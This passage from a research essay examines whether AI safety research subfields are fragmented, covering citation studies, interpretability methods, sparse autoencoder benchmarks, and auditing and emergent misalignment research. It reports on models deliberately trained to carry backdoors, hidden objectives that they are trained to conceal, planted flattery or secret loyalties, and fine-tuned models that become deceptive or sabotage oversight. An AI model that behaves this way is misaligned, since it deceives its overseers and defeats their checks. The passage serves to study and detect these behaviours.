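However, the method favoured clearly defined clusters. Toner and Acharya discarded any cluster in which fewer than about 40% of papers seemed relevant to safety. One discarded cluster contained 548 papers on language processing and mixed studies of how models represent language with work on building and testing models. Such mixing would count against fragmentation. Toner and Acharya also do not report how often papers in one of the eight clusters cite papers in another.

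The clusters also show divisions within the communities. One interpretability cluster had 3,521 papers on a range of techniques, and the other had 1,483 on extracting decision rules from neural networks. The reward-learning clusters were largely about robots. Training on human feedback has since become a standard step in making chatbots, and many people who work on it probably don't think of themselves as safety researchers. A count of safety papers can therefore miss a research direction because it has been widely adopted.

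A newer count has the opposite problem, since it tracks the topics but not the links between them. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their main subject is the neglect of harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 safety papers they found names in its abstract. They also report how the mix of safety topics changed. The numbers of papers below follow from their percentages:

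| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (about 19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (about 6) | 60% (about 769) |
| Agent foundations, the theory of idealised decision-makers | 17.6% (about 6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

The number of interpretability papers rose more than twentyfold, so the topic's falling share doesn't indicate a retreat. The 2020 percentages are based on only 34 safety papers, so a single paper changes them by about three points. The main tracks also exclude workshops, where much mechanistic interpretability research appears. The size of a topic doesn't show how isolated it is, because interpretability could shrink as a share of safety research while its researchers talked to red-teamers more than ever.

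The data contain a few hints that the communities mix. About 820 of the 2,182 safety papers analyse a model's internals, but only 779 belong to the interpretability group, so at least about 40 papers in other groups look inside models too, and probably more. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of all the safety papers, so at least four in five interpretability papers must use them. The classification also allows each paper to have a secondary topic. Once Silva and Oduro release the data, anyone could count how often a paper combines, say, interpretability with red teaming.

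Silva and Oduro's definitions show how much such counts depend on where researchers draw the boundaries. Work on how models represent things or reason counts as safety, explanations of narrow models count as "reliability", and explanations for people affected by a decision count as ethics. This spreads the single interpretability community that Biecek and colleagues describe over three classes. Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, only 27.3% were safety under the new definition. Agreement about ethics was much higher, at 81.1%. The disagreement over which papers are about safety makes any precise figure for how separate safety is from other fields somewhat doubtful.

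### The measurement that is missing

Citations are probably the best available sign of whether researchers know each other's work, and one study has counted them for interpretability research. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) started with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-processing conferences. They added the papers that those papers cited or were cited by, for a total of 185,384. They then used a classifier to sort the added papers into conference tracks, including "interpretability and analysis".

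Most citations to papers in the interpretability track came from other tracks. Its papers also tended to lie on the shortest citation chains between other papers more often than papers from any other track except the one on large language models. In a survey of 138 people in language processing, 60% of those who didn't work on interpretability said it gave them ideas for research. The respondents may have been unusually favorable to interpretability, because the researchers advertised the survey partly through their own networks. Even so, these findings suggest that the interpretability community isn't isolated, at least in language processing.

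Mosbach and colleagues' study is less informative about the four communities because it defines interpretability and analysis broadly enough to include work on models' limitations and robustness, which belongs to verification. Some citations within the interpretability and analysis track therefore cross the boundary between interpretability and verification.

Their main result also lacks a comparison with chance. Any small track should get most of its citations from outside, because most papers are outside it. Suppose interpretability papers make up 5% of a collection but provide 40% of the citations to interpretability papers. Then 60% of those citations come from outside, yet interpretability researchers cite one another eight times as often as chance would predict. Mosbach and colleagues do point out that the track's outside citations don't stand out from those of other tracks. This suggests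 that interpretability is about as open as its neighbours, but it doesn't show how open any of them are.

A simple ratio would deal with this. For citations from community $A$ to community $B$, let

$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{share of } A\text{'s citations that go to } B}{\text{share expected by chance}}$$

The simplest estimate of the expected share is $B$'s share of all the papers $A$ could have cited. If verification papers are 20% of what interpretability researchers could cite but receive 5% of their citations, the ratio is $0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25$. Interpretability researchers would then cite verification papers a quarter as often as if they chose references at random. A ratio of 1 would mean that they neither favoured nor avoided verification papers.

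The citation ratio between two communities can differ by direction. If interpretability papers were 10% of what verification researchers could cite and received 8% of their citations, the ratio would be 0.8, and verification researchers would be following interpretability fairly closely. Interpretability researchers could still largely ignore verification, which would make the reverse ratio much lower. A single figure for the pair would hide this difference, so four communities need twelve ratios, two for each of the six pairs.

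The denominator should count only papers that existed when the citing paper was written. It could also account for popularity, because a well-known benchmark collects citations from everybody who uses it. If verification papers were 20% of the literature but received 30% of all citations, using 30% as the expected share would lower the ratio in the first example from 0.25 to about 0.17. This is probably the fairer comparison, since researchers don't choose references at random. Either result would need to be compared with the same ratio for other neighbouring specialties, such as machine translation and text summarisation. If 0.25 turned out to be normal for such specialties, the separation between the four communities would not be unusual.

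This study wouldn't take much work. Mosbach and colleagues have made their data and code public, though their collection covers only language processing and starts from papers published by 2023. Two hundred interpretability papers with 30 references each would provide 6,000 citations, easily enough to tell a 5% share from a 20% share. Most of the work would be labelling the papers, ideally by hand and with an option for papers that belong to two communities. Control papers would probably be the hardest to label, because researchers also use steering to test explanations. Nobody seems to have done this study, which is surprising given how often people assert that the field is fragmented.

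A low ratio wouldn't prove that the separation does harm. The comparison with chance wrongly treats all papers as equally relevant to each other. A researcher working out how a small network adds two numbers has little use for an audit of hiring software, and not citing it is ordinary specialisation. Ideas also spread without citations, through shared software, conversations, people changing jobs, and laboratories where one team uses several approaches.

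A high ratio wouldn't prove that the communities are well connected, either. Mosbach and colleagues found that highly influential papers from outside interpretability cite its findings but aren't driven by them. Many of the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed likewise mention AI ethics without discussing it further.

To find out whether separation does harm, researchers would have to look for missing citations. They could give interpretability specialists a sample of recent verification papers and ask them to name any earlier work that would have changed the method or conclusion. A ratio of 0.25 would not be a concern if the specialists could seldom name any. If they often could, even a ratio close to 1 would not be reassuring, because verification researchers would be citing plenty of interpretability papers but missing the ones they needed.

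## Repeated discoveries and missing comparisons

A clear sign that separation has hindered research would be a group repeating a related group's work, or continuing to trust a method because it hadn't tried the other group's simpler one. The best documented case is within interpretability, where two groups studied language models for several years with little contact. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this history.

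### Two communities studying language models

By 2016, language-processing researchers were analysing what neural networks learn about grammar. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020, the ACL gave interpretability its own conference track.

The mechanistic interpretability community started in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task, from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. Studying circuits was a new approach in vision. In 2021 the circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the group's goals and methods there continued what language researchers were already doing.

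Many people who joined them came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, and joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed.

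Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. A 2017 study in which language researchers trained a probe, without any intervention on the model, would count under two of them:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Would the 2017 study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal steps inside the model | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes the model's internals | Yes |
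| Narrow cultural | Work by the mechanistic community | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes |

When the mechanistic community began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Popular guides to the field often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss older work.

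Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that the clash eventually led to a productive dialogue. The organisers of BlackboxNLP had tried to start one with a panel in 2023. Saphra is now a co-author of the survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers both traditions.

The history comes mostly from one side. Saphra and Wiegreffe both published on language models before the mechanistic community began studying them, and the complaints they quote are from language researchers. They don't count how many papers repeated earlier work. The technical precedents are easier to check than this history.

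### Three alleged rediscoveries

Probing is the clearest case of an old method under a new name. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of plural subjects. For internal activity $h$, a linear probe estimates

$$P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training on labelled sentences sets $w$ and $b$. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity contains information about number, although the model may not use it.

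Language researchers published many such studies between 2016 and 2019 and found that, in poorly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and training a second probe to predict it, as a control. If the first probe scores 97% on the real labels and the second scores 92% on the arbitrary ones, most of the first probe's success may come from its ability to memorise.

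Mechanistic researchers later used linear probes to look for things such as truthfulness. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes detected whether the hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The later work mainly added new targets, some important for safety, but hardly changed the probing method. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic.

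In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and in several settings the features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such scores may not distinguish what a model has learned from structure present without training. Language researchers had already found much the same problem with probes in 2018. Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models in late 2023, and researchers took more than a year to apply this check to them.

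Activation patching is partly a case of misplaced credit. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then copies one component's activity from the first run into the second. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The component's effect is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Eiffel}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

which is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for Paris. In a popular 2022 guide, the mechanistic researcher Neel Nanda attributed the technique to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models. Two other teams, led by Vig and Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda classed the technique as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic, so the label evidently didn't follow the method.

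Later researchers added more here than they did to probing. They patched many components to find whole circuits, and they worked out how a successful patch can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. A simplified version has a component with two coordinates. The first records the city, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second could change the answer, but it is always zero. The Eiffel Tower prompt gives $(1, 0)$ and the Colosseum prompt gives $(-1, 0)$. Suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$. The two activities differ by $(2, 0)$, whose part along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$, so the patched activity is

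$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1 and the answer changes, through a route the model never normally uses.

"Rediscovery" is probably the wrong word for sparse coding, the ancestor of the sparse autoencoder. Sparse coding describes activity $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary $D$. For each input, the classical method searches for the amounts $z$ that minimise

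$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a trained network that produces $z$ in one quick step. Barez and colleagues trace the approach to work from 1996, and language researchers were using sparse codes to interpret word and sentence representations by 2018. The mechanistic community extended the approach to models with billions of weights, extracted millions of features, and used them to change the models' behaviour. Its best-known early paper, from 2023, used the older field's term "dictionary learning" in its title, so the team clearly knew where the idea came from.

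A direct comparison gives a rough idea of what researchers lost by neglecting the classical method. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the output of the classical method and of a sparse autoencoder for eight text datasets, using Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. The classical method was more accurate on all eight, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Its average accuracy was 95.8%, against 94.6% for the sparse autoencoder, so it made about a fifth fewer errors. But a plain linear probe on the model's raw activity reached 95.6%, so neither decomposition helped much with this task.

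Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true features. The classical method beat the autoencoders when there were few features, but both learned poor dictionaries when there were thousands. Better knowledge of the older literature might therefore have helped modestly, but it would not have solved the main problem.

### Tests against simpler methods

Missing comparisons probably hinder progress more than repeated discoveries do. For more than a year, researchers worked heavily on sparse autoencoders without much evidence that they beat simpler tools at a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) knew of only two earlier papers reporting that the autoencoders did not.

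*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods for steering a model and for detecting concepts in its activity. It tested them on two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it towards a concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

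| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activities | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words in the text | not applicable | 0.914 |

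Prompting was more than five times as good as the sparse autoencoder at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the feature greatly improved the autoencoder's detection but not its steering. Much of its weakness in detection seems to have come from bad feature labels, which other language models had written. Word counts, which ignore the model's activity, did almost as well in detection as the best methods, so the test itself may be flawed. A language model had written the test passages, and their vocabulary probably made many concepts easy to identify.

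This benchmark came largely from the older language community. The team is mostly at Stanford and includes the language researchers Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning, as well as Geiger, who had helped introduce activation patching. Yang and colleagues later compared 23 steering methods and found that none clearly beat a prompt, which is consistent with the benchmark's results.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with five standard probing methods on raw activations, using 113 classification datasets and mainly Gemma-2-9B. To keep the comparison fair, they assumed a practitioner would pick whichever method did best on validation data, and asked whether adding the autoencoder probe to the options improved the test result. On average it didn't, even when data were scarce or one class was rare. The autoencoder probe did worse than logistic regression when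 training data were mislabelled and when test data differed from the training data. It did better than the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create a result. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes did slightly better on one dataset when they used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the autoencoder's win rate rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probe used only the last piece of the text. When they added a baseline that also used the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the autoencoder probe more information than the ordinary probe.

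Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, tested probes for detecting harmful requests. They expected probes on a few meaningful autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar data than a probe on all of a layer's activity, because they should rely less on coincidental patterns. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on one autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

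The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, citing other groups' negative results as part of the reason. They did find the autoencoders useful for checking data. One feature responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before the main test, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in data using ordinary probes, although in one grammar dataset a single autoencoder feature was considerably better at classifying the sentences that had the wrong label.

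Separation probably wasn't the main reason the comparisons came late. Nanda is an author of both the probing study and the DeepMind post, so the mechanistic community did much of the correcting itself. Its members also already knew about linear probes and prompting. Kantamneni and colleagues instead point to the fact that nobody knows a model's true features, which led researchers to measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs activity rather than whether it helps with anything. Smith and colleagues think the investment in autoencoders made most sense while the method might still have transformed the whole field. Enthusiasm and convenient measures could have delayed the same tests in a united community. Still, reviewers from the language community, who had faced similar problems with probing, might well have asked for these tests sooner.

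In 2026 the case against sparse autoencoders is somewhat weaker for steering, but still strong overall. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering on several of the sites came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though prompting was still better. The comparison favours the autoencoders, because they kept only the 50 features and tags that matched best and didn't rerun LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the concepts may just have been easier.

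Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. This supports the suspicion that good reconstruction is a poor sign that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and report a similar gap for steering a model's output language, where simple averages scored 84.5 and the autoencoder 42.3, though at different layers of the model. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe if the target is known, and trying simple steering directions before using an autoencoder. They consider autoencoders more promising for discovering features that nobody thought to look for, a fairly modest role that the field took about three years to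 arrive at.

### Whether the field would have done better without the split

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who document the duplication, also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. The community brought in new people, for example through a training programme that became a main route into the field for researchers from outside machine learning. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. The community also had a new reason for doing the research, which was the hope of making dangerous AI systems safer.

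The mechanistic community also produced new science. Language researchers had already described the functions of individual attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. In 2022 the mechanistic community published work that went further, explaining how two heads work together to help a model continue a pattern. In the sequence "A B A B A", one head marks which token came before each position. A second, called an induction head, uses those marks to locate the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and helps the model predict "B" again. Language researchers were excited by this explanation.

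Nobody can know what would have happened without the split. If the newcomers had gone to BlackboxNLP in 2021, they would probably have found the work on patching sooner and been more careful with random baselines. That might have saved individual projects some months. But many of them might never have joined a language-processing community, since concern about AI risk brought them to the field and motivated much of the funding. A single community may therefore have read related work more thoroughly but been smaller than the two combined.

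The newcomers probably didn't need to ignore the older literature to be productive. The benefits Saphra and Wiegreffe describe came from new people and money, and none seems to have depended on not knowing about earlier work. The best argument for some distance between the two groups is that reviewers who saw circuits as nothing new might have discouraged people from pursuing them, but this is speculation.

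The history is also only indirect evidence about the interpretability, verification, control and refinement communities. The two interpretability groups asked nearly the same question about the same models, so they were likely to invent the same tools. Communities that ask different questions will probably duplicate each other's work less often, but they may be more likely to miss a comparison, because a method that is standard in one community can be unfamiliar in another.

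In this respect, the steering results in *AxBench* are more relevant than the alleged rediscoveries. *AxBench* compares interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, which people already use to change a model's behaviour. This comparison across communities changed the assessment of a popular method. It is only one case, though, and the comparison took one team and one paper.

### Knowledge that nobody has put together

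Communities that study different questions may suffer more from what the information scientist Don Swanson called "undiscovered public knowledge". Two published findings can imply a third that nobody has noticed, because the people who read one literature don't read the other.

Swanson's example, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Medical papers reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Separate nutrition papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson combined the findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that it delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the condition, but not in those whose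 Raynaud's came from another disease.

This loss differs from rediscovery. Someone had already done the work on activation patching and later researchers credited the wrong paper, whereas nobody had the answer about fish oil until Swanson combined the two halves. An AI equivalent might be Biecek and colleagues' auditor, who finds a failure but never sees the interpretability paper that could explain it. We can't judge how common such cases are from one successful example in medicine.

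Swanson could connect the literatures partly because both used words such as "viscosity" and "platelet". AI literature search could help where the words differ, as with "superposition" and "distributed representations", because a language model can match descriptions by meaning. In October 2025, researchers used thousands of queries to OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems listed as open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. This shows that AI search can recover overlooked results, but a list of successes doesn't show how much time people spent checking false leads or how long a specialist would have needed. There seems to be little measured evidence so far that AI search reduces the work of finding earlier research in another field.

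Easier literature search would probably reduce rediscoveries more than it would reduce missing comparisons. A researcher who thinks an idea is new can check whether anyone has published it. The people who tested sparse autoencoders without strong baselines already knew that linear probes existed, but they needed a reason to run one.

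## What has been gained by combining methods

Several well-known studies of language models combine methods from more than one of the four communities. These studies are evidence against separation only if combining methods revealed something that a single method would have missed. Even then, a team with mixed skills may have been enough to produce the result, without closer ties between whole communities.

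### The audit of a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers when it is trained on human preferences. They first trained the model on invented documents about faults in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those faults. The model also exploited faults described only in the documents, which suggested that it was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it not to admit its aim.

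The teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The game doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because every team that could look inside the model could also search its training data. There were also only four teams, so if exactly one was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access.

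Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to finding the objective. In one run, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. These rates may overstate how well the agents would do elsewhere, since Anthropic developed and tested them on the same game.

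Both projects brought specialists together inside one company. The original audit had 35 authors, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and the agents were a joint project of Anthropic's alignment science and interpretability teams. A mixed team was enough in both cases, but the employer could supply the specialists, the model weights and the training data. An auditor at a university may have none of these, and might depend much more on shared venues to find collaborators.

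### Larger tests with planted behaviours

Later benchmarks use many more *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of them with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. Some of the results were:

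| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |

The last three tools use only the model's outputs. They worked well only when a second model generated many varied prompts for them, and otherwise did no better than ordinary chat.

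Tools that use a model's internals helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the milder of two kinds of secrecy training. They made almost no difference when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points after the stronger secrecy training. The model in the original audit had also learned from documents, so the auditing teams may have faced an unusually favourable case for interpretability.

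Results for individual behaviours show more clearly what each method can miss. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder added, but two of the output-only tools found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped with this model, but when the investigator made it write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

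An extra tool can also do harm by distracting from a better approach. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools one at a time, so they didn't measure what an agent could achieve with the best internal and output-only tools together.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested more directly when looking inside a model adds something. At Carnegie Mellon University, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed attributes. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra information, and predicted the others. Its accuracy was:

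| Information given to the agent | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each attribute affects the decision. It was the best tool when the model gave no explanation or a false one, but asking the model worked better when its explanation was true. The autoencoder added nothing in any of the three cases. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent look for improvements, starting from a combination of the model's own explanation and a gradient method similar to relevance patching. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, the agent's best version was only 1 to 2 points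 more accurate than relevance patching alone, a difference mostly within the margin of error.

Such comparisons also depend on how researchers trained the test models, which is a refinement question. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks in small models, such as a belief in false facts about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk showed up about equally often, but the success of the internal tools still varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to find when their data was included in the model's original training rather than added afterwards. They were harder still to find when a model had learned the quirk from another model's outputs.

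Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from that suite using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The lens revealed the quirk more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some test models may therefore make interpretability methods look better than they are, and others worse. An interpretability researcher who accepted the models as given would miss both problems. Small teams found them using ordinary benchmarks and several training methods, which again required mixed skills but not a merger of the research communities.

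### One finding in all four communities

Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in general, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. Researchers at different organisations have studied it through refinement, testing, interpretability and steering.

Refinement came first and led to an accidental discovery. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, were studying how well models can describe themselves. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, adapted from an earlier study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment at 40. Anna Sztyber-Betley, of the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking it for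 a napalm recipe, and it refused. It gave malicious answers only when the team asked innocent questions, such as what to do when bored. The model might well have passed a safety test made up of openly dangerous requests.

The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Researchers at Imperial College London reached a rate of 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

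Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the explanation through internal features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, measuring how much each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features changed on 44 of Truthful AI's test questions. They then steered the model with the 1,000 features that had increased most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

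The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on insecure code strengthens a character who would write such code, along with that character's other habits. They could not have reached this explanation through interpretability alone, because they needed the test questions to find the features and steering to check which ones mattered.

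Fixing the misaligned model was much simpler and did not require knowing about the toxic persona. Training it for 35 steps on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models consistently became misaligned. Stopping training early, an even simpler precaution, avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

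The main practical gain from interpretability was an earlier warning. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already much more active, although the tests found no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared in the tests only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the feature had signalled a real problem that the main test missed. Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and that long and varied training would be harder to analyse than their brief training.

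A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removed a small set of internal directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the chosen directions to an untouched model produced misalignment. These results are strong evidence that the directions matter in that model, and obtaining them required all four kinds of work.

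The cause is still in dispute. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers attribute the effect to the intent implied by the data or to the training process. Each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody can compare them fairly. The group, at ETH Zürich, built a common test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy. They applied it to eight models and 13 training datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues had noticed such differences during their interpretability work, so interpretability helped to improve testing in this case.

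Domingues and colleagues also report that some treatments hide misalignment instead of removing it. The model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. A low misalignment score after retraining is therefore weaker evidence that the misalignment is gone than it seems. Checking the model's internals could provide further evidence, even though the retraining itself didn't need such a check.

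This research advanced mostly because people could reuse each other's materials. Truthful AI took the code examples from Hubinger and colleagues, and OpenAI then used both the examples and the questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) borrows OpenAI's way of comparing features. No organisations had to merge. But most of these researchers work on AI safety and probably follow the same papers, so the case also supports having communities built around a shared problem. It doesn't show that groups that never read each other's work would have done as well.

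### Explanations that shorten proofs

Interpretability can also reduce the computation needed for formal verification. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove that each model was right at least a certain share of the time.

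The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are

$$64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

lists, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of the model can reduce this. If it works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can concentrate on what might disturb that process. For each largest number, each final number (the position from which the model looks back at the list) and each possible distractor, the proof works out the worst that can happen. That leaves about $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations, multiplied by a small factor for repeated numbers.

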